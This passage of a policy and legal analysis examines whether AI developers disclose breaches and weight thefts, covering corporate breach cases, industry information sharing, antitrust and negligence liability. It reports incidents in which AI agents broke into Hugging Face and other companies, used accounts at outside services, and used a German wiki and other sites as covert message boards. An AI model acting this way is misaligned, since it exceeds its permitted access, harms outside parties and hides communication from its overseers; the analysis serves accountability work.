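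Uber paid $148 million to settle with the US states. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. A judge later sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. Sullivan argued on appeal that the agreement with the hackers had made their access authorised, so there was no felony to conceal. The appeal court rejected this argument and upheld the conviction in March 2025.

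The ruling would matter to a developer tempted to pay a thief to delete stolen weights and call the payment a research reward. The developer also could not check that the thief had deleted every copy. But the jury convicted Sullivan of actively hiding a crime and misleading an investigation already under way, so his case is a weaker warning to a security chief who simply says nothing.

State law required Uber to notify the drivers, and securities law prohibited Yahoo from misleading its investors. These laws didn't prevent the companies from delaying disclosure, but they let the authorities punish the delays afterwards.

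### OpenAI tells its staff

OpenAI had more freedom to decide whether to disclose a breach when a hacker got into its internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details of the company's AI designs from a forum where employees discussed their work, but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the board and told staff at a company meeting that April, but they didn't tell the FBI or the public. The public learned of the theft from *The New York Times* on 4 July 2024.

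The newspaper's sources said the executives had two reasons. The hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and the executives didn't consider the theft a threat to national security because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

The first reason accounts only for harm to customers. Someone could copy a dangerous model without taking any customer data, and hospitals would still be at risk. The second reason depended on a judgement about the hacker that the FBI was better placed to make. The company could have asked the FBI in confidence, without alarming anyone.

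The OpenAI breach is the closest known precedent from a frontier developer, and the company kept quiet about it for at least 14 months. OpenAI could fairly reply that talk about designs is much less dangerous than a working model, and that it might have called the FBI if the hacker had taken weights. After the intrusion, an employee named Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote to the board to argue that the company wasn't doing enough to stop foreign spies. OpenAI later dismissed him but said his concerns weren't the reason.

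### Two weeks of unauthorised access to Mythos

A group gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026, and Bloomberg revealed it on 21 April. The group itself provided screenshots and a live demonstration as proof, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Two days after the story broke, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the group reportedly still had access.

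Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorised access" through a contractor's systems and had no evidence that the access had gone further. It didn't say when it had first heard of the group. It may have learned from Bloomberg's reporters, in which case it concealed nothing but had failed to notice two weeks of regular use. If it already knew, it had not disclosed this publicly, and some of the roughly 50 organisations with official access might reasonably have wanted to know.

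Anthropic had a motive for silence. It was suing the US Defense Department at the time, and The Next Web notes that its case rested partly on how carefully it controls its strongest models. This shows that a developer can have strong reasons to keep quiet that have nothing to do with an FBI investigation, though it isn't evidence that Anthropic hid anything.

### Hugging Face publishes before it knows the culprit

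Hugging Face was quicker in July 2026, and it published before it knew whose AI had broken in.

| Date | Who told whom | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face told the public, and said it had reported the break-in to law enforcement | An AI agent had broken in; users should replace their access tokens as a precaution |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer | It wanted to know whether the break-in had affected its own data |
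| 20 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face | Its own models were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public | Its own models were responsible |
| 28 July | OpenAI told the public | The models had also used accounts at four other services, and it was notifying the services' owners |
| 26 August | OpenAI told the public | A 37-page technical report |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts OpenAI's first contact a day earlier, based on a talk the company gave in August.

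*OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) counts from 11 July, when the break-in began. Ten days is a fair measure of how long Hugging Face had to manage without the information, but OpenAI didn't hide what it knew for that long. On 20 July, its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials they had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them after its own break-in. OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident, and told Hugging Face the same day. Fortune (2026) similarly reports that OpenAI apparently didn't know its models had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the incident.

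OpenAI could have known sooner, because an alert on 27 June had led its responders to the same series of tests. But the on-call staff advised that the tests didn't need to stop. The company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Hugging Face's announcement helped OpenAI make the connection, even though Hugging Face couldn't name the attacker. Similarly, after a weight theft, a hospital that published the details of a strange AI-run attack could give a developer its first clue that a stolen copy of its model was in use. This is a good reason for any sharing arrangement to let downstream defenders warn developers, as well as the reverse.

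OpenAI didn't publicly mention the four accounts on other services until 28 July, a week after its first announcement, though the models had started using one of them by 9 July. OpenAI gave no dates for its private messages to the services' owners, so some owners may have heard much earlier. It said two of the accounts were read-only and played no part in the break-in, and it reported no sign of wider harm to the services.

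### How forthcoming OpenAI was

OpenAI's conduct in July is good evidence that AI companies sometimes disclose embarrassing incidents. It named itself within about a day of making the connection, though it may have had no legal duty to. Bastians and Herbosch note that it also told the EU's AI Office. According to the unsigned article *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before the public heard.

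OpenAI also asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what had happened, and they published a 91-page analysis. The company limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that they had only a few days at OpenAI's offices and that their scope left out a later break-in to the company's own systems. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for access, which gives them a reason to go easy on it.

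A voluntary disclosure can be prompt and honest and still omit what a regulator needs to know. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave documents to the European AI Office voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The office had gained its enforcement powers in August.

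While OpenAI was dealing with the Hugging Face incident, it did not disclose another one. Beginning in May, its AI agents had used DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers, as a message board. In June the wiki's moderator was deleting the agents' pages. Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters on 4 September that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks (*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*). Their sources were unnamed, but outside researchers had also found signs that OpenAI employees had visited the site.

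OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. It denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, and said that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so didn't belong in that report. It also said, correctly, that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents, but it could have emailed the website's moderator without one.

OpenAI may have told a regulator about the wiki incident before the Reuters story made it public. The European Commission has confirmed that OpenAI filed a report on the incident but won't say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Nolan writes that Pat Ryan, a Democratic congressman, said OpenAI refused to answer when he and a colleague asked, after the Hugging Face break-in, whether it knew of similar cases.

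More disclosures followed once the story was public. On 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman reported that researchers had found more than ten further websites (*OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*). A week later, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour by its models, with a voluntary policy for disclosing future cases (*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). The policy covers models that misbehave, so it does not commit OpenAI to disclosing the theft of a model.

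A cynical explanation for the difference is that OpenAI spoke up about the Hugging Face break-in because Hugging Face had already gone public and had found the address of an OpenAI system in its own investigation, whereas hardly anyone was watching an old wiki. A more innocent explanation is that OpenAI considered a break-in at a major platform more serious than unwanted posts on a site that anyone could edit. Both probably played a part, but two incidents aren't enough to show how much each mattered.

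OpenAI has also disclosed a theft from its own systems. In May 2026 an attacker planted malicious code in TanStack, a set of free software libraries. According to Sharma's *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*, OpenAI admitted that the attack had affected two employees' devices and that someone had taken a limited set of credentials from its internal code. This was easier to admit because the attack was already public and had come through someone else's software, though OpenAI may also have become more open since 2023.

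### Not telling, and not knowing

Each delay includes the time the company took to learn what had happened and the time it then took to tell the public, and only the second can be concealment.

| Case | Before the company knew | From knowing to public disclosure | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, 2013 theft | About 39 months | About 1 month | Yahoo announced it after law enforcement showed it the data |
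| Yahoo, 2014 theft | Days | About 21 months | Yahoo announced it during the sale to Verizon |
| Uber | About a month | About a year | A new chief executive announced it |
| OpenAI's forum | Unknown | At least 14 months | Unnamed insiders told a newspaper |
| Claude Mythos | At most 2 weeks | At most 2 weeks | The group showed Bloomberg |
| Hugging Face break-in (OpenAI's part) | 9 days | 1 day | OpenAI announced it after the victim had published |
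| German wiki | Unknown | Weeks, according to Reuters' sources | Outside researchers and insiders told Reuters |

A legal deadline for warnings would have made a large difference after the 2014 theft from Yahoo, the Uber breach and perhaps the breach of OpenAI's forum. It would have made no difference to the 2013 theft from Yahoo until late 2016, because Yahoo didn't know about that theft before then. Better logs and regular searches would have helped more in that case.

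Some cases fall in between, because a company can avoid finding out what happened. According to the SEC, Yahoo's managers and lawyers heard about the 2014 theft but failed to investigate it properly, so they could tell themselves they had nothing definite to announce. OpenAI's staff looked into the June alert and let the tests continue, which looks more like a mistake than deliberate avoidance. Outsiders can rarely tell the two apart without the company's internal messages, which they usually see only after a lawsuit or a criminal trial.

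### What pushes a company to disclose

In nearly all these cases, the truth came out through someone who hadn't made the decision to stay silent, or because a victim or an outsider already knew part of the story. Khosrowshahi is the clearest example because he could announce Uber's breach as his predecessor's failure, without having to admit his own as Sullivan would have. An executive who has kept a theft quiet for a month has more reason to keep it quiet, because the delay is now embarrassing too.

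Companies that disclose breaches can also end up worse off than those that don't. Arnold and Llerena argue that while reporting remains almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. OpenAI's experience supports this. After its July announcement, AI executives publicly demanded more details, according to Fortune (2026), and congressmen and European regulators sent questions. A rival that had hidden a similar incident would have faced fewer questions.

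Anthropic is the best counterexample. In July 2026 it disclosed three break-ins by its own models, although two of the victims hadn't noticed and it could probably have kept those two secret. The Hugging Face story may have made disclosure easier, since regulators and reporters were paying attention and a later leak would have looked terrible. FireEye also announced the theft of its tools in 2020, at some cost to its share price, though a security company has a special interest in looking candid about attacks.

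A developer whose weights were stolen would face less outside pressure to disclose than the companies in most of these breaches did. Stolen personal data tends to turn up for sale, and the people it belongs to complain. Hugging Face could find traces of OpenAI's systems because the attack came from them, but a thief would run a stolen model on other machines, so the victims would find nothing that pointed to the developer. The chance of exposure, q in the earlier calculation, would therefore be low. If a developer put it at 20 per cent, the penalty for concealment would have to be more than four times the cost of disclosure before disclosure became the cheaper choice.

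### The cases nobody knows about

These breaches are a biased sample because all of them eventually became public. If companies suffered 100 serious thefts, disclosed 60 promptly and hid 40, and 10 of the hidden ones leaked, the public would see 70 thefts. Only one in seven of those would have been hidden at first, compared with two in five of all thefts.

There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because people remember scandals. Far more people have heard of Uber's payment to the hackers than of any company that sent a routine notice on time, so a list of famous breaches makes companies look worse than they are. Nobody can tell from such cases how often companies conceal thefts, or whether AI developers do so more than others.

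The cases do show that large companies, including a frontier developer, have knowingly kept thefts from the public for more than a year. In the day 0 case, the developer has called the FBI, which OpenAI didn't do in 2023. But its lawyers could still point out that the thief took no customer data, and the FBI would also be asking the developer to stay silent.

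## Whether rival AI developers warn one another

A developer that hides a theft from the public could still tell its competitors in private. Six large AI companies have a confidential arrangement for sharing information about threats, but using it is voluntary. Nothing they have published about it mentions stolen weights. They have cooperated more readily against Chinese companies that imitate their models' answers, because a company can complain about imitation without admitting to a break-in.

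### Why a competitor is also a defender

A thief who has stolen from one AI developer may be able to use the same method against others. Developers rent computers from some of the same cloud providers and build on much of the same free software, so a flaw at one supplier can expose several of them. A foreign intelligence service that has recruited an engineer at one company may be approaching engineers at others. A rival that hears of the theft within a day can search its logs for the same intruder and disconnect the affected supplier.

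Some attackers already target several developers at once. According to MeriTalk, the Chinese firms that US agencies accused of distillation had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, which are made by four competing companies. ASIS International describes relay software that helps users in China get around the American companies' restrictions, including code advertised as converting requests between the formats of OpenAI, Claude and Gemini. People had copied and modified two of the code repositories about 11,000 times. Stealing weights is much harder than sending questions through a relay, but a thief who wanted one frontier model would probably want others too.

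A rival can also help protect hospitals by using its own model to search for software flaws. In the earlier example of a thief with ten usable flaws, the developer's own search left a 65 per cent chance that at least one still worked. If the rival's model independently caught nine-tenths of the flaws that the first search missed, that chance would fall to about 10 per cent. Two models trained on similar data would miss some of the same flaws, so the real gain would be smaller.

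### Two firms and a reason to keep quiet

Suppose two developers each suffer one break-in a year. A warning saves the other firm $10 million but costs the sender $4 million in reputation and legal exposure. The table shows each firm's yearly gain or loss, in millions of dollars, compared with neither firm warning the other.

| | B warns | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A warns | A gains 6, B gains 6 | A loses 4, B gains 10 |
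| A stays silent | A gains 10, B loses 4 | No change for either |

Whatever B does, A is $4 million better off if it says nothing. B has the same incentive, so both stay silent and give up the $6 million each would have gained if both had shared.

This can change if the firms face the same choice every year. Suppose each firm stops warning the other for good once it catches the other being silent. A firm that keeps quiet and is caught saves 4 this year but loses 6 in every later year, so sharing is worthwhile if it values each year at least 40 per cent as much as the one before. But a theft is easy to hide. If a silent firm had only a one in five chance of being caught, it would have to value each year at least 77 per cent as much as the one before for sharing to be worthwhile.

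Anonymity makes sending a warning less risky for the sender, but not if there are only two firms, because the recipient knows who sent it. It works a little better with six firms, and better still if the warning leaves out details that would identify the victim. US pilots can report their own mistakes to a programme run by NASA, which removes their names before it shares the lessons. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, including whether they protect reporters' anonymity and how they enforce reporting.

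A law could also require the warning. If a developer that stayed silent had a one in five chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $20 million to outweigh the $4 million cost of warning its rivals.

Admitting a weight theft might be so embarrassing that even repeated dealings wouldn't lead firms to warn each other. If each admission cost $12 million, two firms that always warned each other would each lose $2 million a year, so both would reasonably prefer silence. The warnings might save hospitals far more than that, but the firms wouldn't receive those savings.

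### The agreement of March 2025

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which they share information. In March 2025 all six signed an agreement covering three kinds of information, which the Forum sets out in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

| Category | The Forum's examples | What might fit after a weight theft |
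|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Ways round a model's safeguards; corrupted training data | The flaw that let the thief in |
| Threats | Possible attackers, their methods, technical indicators | Who the thief may be, and the addresses used |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with biological weapons or cyberattacks; model autonomy | What the stolen model can do |

The term "threats" may not cover a theft that has already succeeded. The announcement defines threats as those "directed to the unauthorized access or manipulation of frontier AI models". In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* defined them as "attempts" to gain such access. Every successful theft starts as an attempt, so a developer could surely describe the thief's methods under either wording. A cautious lawyer could still argue that the loss of the weights is a separate fact outside the agreement. That argument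 would hardly matter, because members don't have to share anything.

According to the February update, members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of "jailbreaks" (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols. The Forum said its system kept these exchanges confidential and protected intellectual property. It did not say how many warnings members had shared or give an example of one that had stopped an attack. Three months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had said the details of how the agreement was used were unclear, and they remained largely unclear after the update.

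Members also face limits on what they can do with a warning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, such as improving threat detection and repairing flaws in the recipient's own systems, but alerting a hospital isn't one of them. A rival that learned of a theft through the Forum would probably need permission from the developer whose weights were stolen before telling anyone outside the Forum.

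The same paper explains that companies hold back because they may fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants sharing arrangements that don't accidentally trigger a duty to report to the government. This would encourage frankness but also let a developer tell five competitors about a theft without telling any official. The Forum says in slides for a May 2026 workshop that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

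On day 1 of the running example, the developer could give the other five companies what they most need without mentioning its weights:

> Someone got into an AI company's systems through a remote-support tool that several of us use. Please disconnect the tool, then search your logs from 20 November onward for the addresses below. Ring the Forum if you find a match.

The Forum could pass this on without naming the developer. The recipients would guess that something serious had happened, but they could only suspect which of the others was affected.

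### Cooperation against distillation

The best-documented information sharing among rivals concerns distillation. In February 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed attempts to extract their models' abilities through distillation. Just Security reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect these attempts.

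On 8 September, the US agencies published an advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the copying, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). They described the copying as the "core" of the firms' development strategy, CyberScoop reports. The advisory lists which models each firm targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

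AFCEA reports that the countermeasures included more information sharing between model developers, cloud platforms and the services that resell access to several models. Two days later WaterISAC, the water industry's sharing centre, sent the advisory to its members (*China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). A waterworks can do almost nothing about distillation, so a warning about a stolen model that could attack its pumps would have been more useful.

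The two-firm example helps explain why developers were willing to cooperate against distillation. Distillation is ongoing, so a company that shares what it knows today can expect something useful in return soon. Each company sees only part of a campaign, such as a group of suspicious accounts, and learns more when they share information. Complaining about distillation does little harm to a company's reputation, because customers already knew that anyone could send the model questions, and it implies that the model is worth copying. It may also win the companies help from the US government against foreign competitors.

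A developer that admits losing its weights has few of these advantages. It has to explain its own security failure to companies that want its customers, perhaps just before selling shares to the public, and it may wait years for a rival to give it a similar warning.

Developers may risk less by admitting an incident after another developer has done so. In August 2026 Meta became the third major AI developer to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during testing, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed similar incidents, so Meta had less reason to fear being singled out. The first developer to admit a weight theft would not have that reassurance.

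### How much antitrust law explains

Companies also blame antitrust law for their caution. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, prohibits those that restrain trade. Courts condemn price fixing automatically, but for most other agreements they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that uncertainty can deter companies even from work that courts would probably allow.

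Antitrust uncertainty does seem to have limited what rival developers discuss about distillation. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, testified that members took "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify it, and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which quotes him, explains that company lawyers struggle to approve direct contact between researchers at rival firms, and that getting an opinion from the authorities can take months. Its authors' organisation helped shape a bill on the subject, so they have a stake in this explanation, but they accept that competition and personal rivalries matter too.

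Antitrust law is a weaker excuse for silence about a theft. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, and the 2015 sharing law, while it remains in force, also protects such sharing from antitrust claims. According to an article in Just Security, that law doesn't cover the newer AI risks. But telling a competitor how an intruder got in is ordinary cybersecurity information sharing, whatever the intruder took.

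Describing the stolen model is harder. The 2014 statement left an exception for information that might reveal business details or affect prices, according to FDD (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank. A competitor would like to know an unreleased model's abilities and launch date. A developer can leave both out of its first message, since a rival can search its own logs without them. An agreement among several developers to delay their next models after a theft would be much riskier, because courts could treat it as a restriction on output.

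Congress may settle some of this. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would protect companies that share information about AI theft by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran when the theft poses a significant threat to national security. It would also cover information about some other vulnerabilities to unauthorised access, which would help a developer that doesn't yet know who the thief is. The company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address those risks. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators have also tried to add such an exemption to the annual defence bill.

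Legal protection would remove one reason for silence, but a developer could still keep quiet to protect its reputation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies are planning a shared body modelled on the regulator that oversees US brokers. Antitrust fears haven't stopped that plan, but the companies don't have to admit to anything to join.

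### Developers outside the Forum

According to Just Security, neither SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, nor any startup is a member of the Forum. Yet Grok was one of the models the Chinese firms allegedly copied. The Forum said in February 2026 that it planned to try sharing information with other frontier developers, and it was still working on this in May. A small developer has fewer people watching its logs than Google does, so it may need a warning more.

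Companies that publish their weights would still benefit from warnings, because a thief could take an unreleased model before the company had tested it or decided whether publishing it was safe. Publishing weights doesn't bar a company from the Forum, as Meta's membership shows. The absence of hosting firms such as Fireworks AI, which store other companies' weights, is more worrying.

Chinese developers are the hardest case. An American company that suspected Chinese spies of a theft would be reluctant to tell a Chinese laboratory anything. Meserole has also asked for clearer guidance on what export-control law allows companies to share. But a criminal gang could steal weights from DeepSeek, just as it could from OpenAI, and use them to attack American hospitals. There is no public sign that DeepSeek has a channel for warning anyone in the United States. National cyber agencies could share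 a basic description of the intruder's methods without revealing much about either company's models.

### Rivals or hospitals first

Rival AI developers have a good claim to hear how the thief got in before hospitals do. They can close the same route within hours, while a hospital can't do anything with the name of an AI company's remote-support tool. Each theft a rival prevents also leaves hospitals facing one fewer dangerous model.

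A rival company doesn't have the same claim as downstream defenders to be told first that a developer's dangerous model has been stolen. It isn't the most likely victim of attacks using the model, and it could profit from the news by courting the developer's customers or tipping off a reporter. Researchers also often move between AI companies, so if the suspect is an employee, news from a careless call to a rival might reach one of the suspect's friends. The developer should speak only to the rival's security chief, after checking with the FBI.

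The developer should tell browser makers and DNA synthesis firms about the model's abilities before it tells any competitor that doesn't need the information for its own defence. Several of the Forum's members, including Google and Microsoft, make both browsers and AI models, so the developer would have to call their browser engineers separately and ask them not to tell their AI colleagues. Hospitals and power companies could wait a few days for their instructions if the police had a real chance of recovering the copy, but the need to call five competitors wouldn't justify a longer delay. If the Gold Eagle clearinghouse works as planned, a developer could use it to send urgent fixes to hospitals and power companies without first warning its rivals.

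## Whether a developer could be liable for staying silent

If a thief used a stolen model to attack a hospital, the hospital could sue the developer for failing to warn it. No US court is known to have decided such a case. The hospital could reasonably argue that the developer owed it a warning, but it would struggle to prove that a warning would have prevented the damage. It would usually do better to sue over the developer's careless security, which let the thief steal the model. The state AI laws don't require developers to report a theft that hasn't hurt anyone, so either claim would rest on negligence law, which judges have developed case by case and which differs between states.

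### What the hospital would have to prove

A negligence claim has four elements. The defendant must have owed the plaintiff a duty of care and been less careful than a reasonable person would have been (breach). That carelessness must have caused the plaintiff's loss (causation), and the loss must be of a kind the law compensates (harm). A judge decides whether there was a duty, often before the plaintiff has seen any of the defendant's internal records, so a developer that wins on duty might never have to disclose its logs.

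The general rule favours the developer. As the Supreme Court of California states it, nobody has a duty "to control the conduct of another, nor to warn those endangered". The court applied the rule strictly in *Davidson v. City of Westminster* (1982). Police officers were secretly watching a laundromat for a man who had been stabbing women. They saw a likely suspect go in and out but didn't warn the woman inside, and he stabbed her. The court held that the officers had no duty to warn her.

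The main exception is for a defendant who has a special relationship with either the dangerous person or the victim. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), a patient, Prosenjit Poddar, had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police briefly detained him and let him go, nobody warned her or her parents, and two months later he killed her. The Supreme Court of California allowed her parents to sue the therapists, whose relationship with Poddar gave them a duty to protect her. It found that the police had no such duty.

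Four years later the court refused to extend this duty to the public at large. Alameda County had released a boy who had threatened to kill a young child in his neighbourhood, without saying which one, and he then killed a child there. *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980) held that the county didn't have to warn the neighbours. According to a later decision quoted in Alexi's *Does a court have a duty to warn the public*, the judges thought a general warning would do little to make children safer, and they worried about harm to parole and probation programmes. Justice Tobriner, who had written the *Tarasoff* opinion, dissented, arguing that the duty should cover all foreseeable victims, whether or not anyone could name them.

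*Thompson* seriously weakens the claim of a hospital that was one of thousands of possible targets, and the experiments with security warnings support the judges' doubts about general alerts. But the county hadn't made the boy dangerous, whereas the developer built the model.

### Defendants who create the danger

The law imposes greater duties on people who create a risk. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law by a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, has two relevant sections. Courts often follow it but don't have to.

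Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably allows someone else's misconduct. This supports a claim over poor security. Section 39 covers people whose earlier conduct created a continuing risk of physical harm, of a type characteristic of that conduct. They must take reasonable care to prevent or reduce the harm, even if they did nothing wrong at first. For example, a driver whose car breaks down on a dark road should try to warn the traffic behind.

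Section 39 is the hospital's best argument for a duty to warn. The developer would reply that harm from a crime isn't characteristic of training a model. That argument would be hard to maintain if the developer's own safety framework listed theft of the weights as a leading danger, though a court might still think the section was meant for simpler hazards.

The closest decided case is *United States of America v. Stevens*, which the Supreme Court of Florida decided in 2008. Robert Stevens died in 2001 after someone mailed anthrax to the Florida publisher where he worked. His widow sued the US government and a private laboratory, Battelle, alleging that poor security had let someone take the bacteria. The defendants argued that they had no duty to protect a stranger and couldn't control an unknown criminal. Four of the five participating judges held that a laboratory handling such materials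 owes the general public reasonable care to stop anyone from taking them. The dissenting judge would have applied strict liability, which doesn't depend on carelessness, but only for people the laboratory should have known were likely to be harmed.

The ruling only let the case proceed. The government settled in 2011 for $2.5 million, so no jury decided whether the laboratories had been careless.

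| Case | Source of the danger | Defendant's connection to it | Could anyone identify the victim beforehand? | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tarasoff* | A patient | Treated him | Yes | Yes |
| *Thompson* | A boy in custody | Released him | No | No |
| *Davidson* | A man stabbing women | Watched him | Yes | No |
| *Stevens* | Stolen anthrax | Kept and handled it | No | Yes, to keep it secure |
| Day 0 | A stolen model | Built and stored it | No | Undecided |

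The day 0 case is most like *Stevens*, but *Stevens* was about security, not warnings. The judges based their ruling partly on the "virtual impossibility of potential victims to protect themselves" once anthrax is loose. A hospital suing a developer for staying silent would have to argue almost the opposite, that it could have protected itself if somebody had warned it.

### Careless security and later silence

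In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan discusses a developer whose weak protections let an insider steal a model and kill many people with it. He concludes that negligence law would apply, but that product liability, the law on defective goods, wouldn't, because the developer never sold or distributed the model. Courts sometimes excuse defendants from responsibility for other people's crimes, but he finds that they often don't when someone has stolen a dangerous object and the harm was severe and easy to foresee.

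A claim that the developer should have warned others would matter most when its security was good. If a foreign intelligence service defeated precautions that any expert would call reasonable, the developer could still be liable for carelessly staying silent after the theft. It would owe damages only for harm that a warning could have prevented. Suppose the thieves did $10 million of damage on day 20 and $30 million on day 50. If defenders warned on day 2 needed 30 days to put useful defences in place, they would have been ready on day 32, so the developer's silence could have caused only the $30 million loss.

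In 1947 the judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is negligent if the burden of taking a precaution was less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. This gives a rough test of whether silence was careless, and it is close to the earlier rule for widening a warning, p × B > C. In the example with a 30 per cent chance of theft, telling the limited circle passed that rule but telling the public did not. By Hand's test, a developer would therefore be careless if it kept the news from the circle, but not if it only decided against a public announcement.

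Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but the example helps address *Thompson*. A court could recognise a duty of reasonable care without requiring a developer to warn every possible victim, because the developer could meet that duty by telling browser makers, synthesis firms and ISACs.

### Would a warning have made a difference?

The hospital would normally have to show that, more likely than not, a warning would have prevented its loss. It would first have to prove that the attackers used the stolen model, but such use leaves no record on the developer's servers. *A new day has dawned*, a lawyer's guide to AI security incidents (Gold, 2026), adds that courts have little experience with the kind of expert evidence needed to link a compromised model to a particular harm.

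The hospital would also have to show that it would have acted on the warning in time. In the Heartbleed experiment, only about one operator in eight started patching within eight days because of a warning email. If the hospital behaved like the average operator, the chance that a warning would have led it to act in time would be far below the "more likely than not" standard.

Courts sometimes make it easier to prove that a warning would have prevented the harm. In cases about missing product warnings, some courts presume that the plaintiff would have followed a proper warning unless the defendant shows otherwise. Ramakrishnan also describes *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), in which a ship's captain didn't try to rescue a sailor who had fallen overboard and was last seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing. Nobody could show that a search would have found him,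 but the court still awarded full damages. The case would help a hospital only modestly, because a captain has a much closer relationship with his crew than a developer has with a hospital. A developer could also respond to any presumption by listing updates the hospital hadn't installed, as evidence that it wouldn't have acted on a warning.

The hospital might do better to argue that the developer should have warned a browser maker. The hospital would have to show that the browser maker would have fixed the flaw before the attack and that the fix would have reached the hospital's machines. Browser makers have a good record of fixing flaws, and their updates often install automatically.

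Even a hospital that proved all this might recover little, because negligence law gives only narrow protection against purely financial loss. After a gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, local businesses lost customers when thousands of residents moved out. California's supreme court held in 2019 that the businesses couldn't recover those losses from the gas company. NotPetya's largest estimated losses were of the same kind, since they fell on the customers of infected companies. A patient whose ventilator stopped would have a much stronger claim than a hospital that had to cancel appointments. The law is less settled on whether wiped files count as damaged property.

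### Stolen cars, guns and explosives

A developer would also argue that the thief's crime, not its own conduct, caused the harm. Courts have considered this argument many times in cases about stolen property.

Car owners often win when they are sued over harm done with their stolen cars. In *Demelus v. King Motor*, described by Florida Legal Blog (2010), a man hurt in a crash with a stolen car sued the dealer it was stolen from. The dealer argued that the theft was unforeseeable and won without a trial. But California's supreme court took a stricter view in *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), where drunken young men started a bulldozer that its owners had left unlocked, and it ran away downhill into people's homes. The judges thought the bulldozer called for more care than a car because it could do so much damage and was tempting to meddle with.

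Courts have reached different results in cases about guns and explosive chemicals. In *Estate of Strever v. Cline* (1996), boys took a gun from an unlocked truck and one of them shot another. Montana's supreme court held that the gun's owner had a duty to store it safely but was not liable, because the boys' conduct had broken the chain of causation. In *Kush v. City of Buffalo* (1983), teenage employees stole chemicals from a poorly secured school storeroom and left them in bushes, where an eight-year-old found them and was badly burned. New York's highest court held the city liable because theft was an obvious risk of leaving the chemicals unsecured.

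The *Kush* approach suits model weights better. A developer guards its weights largely because someone might steal and misuse them, so it can't convincingly claim that their theft and misuse were unforeseeable. The older *Restatement (Second)* has a rule to the same effect.

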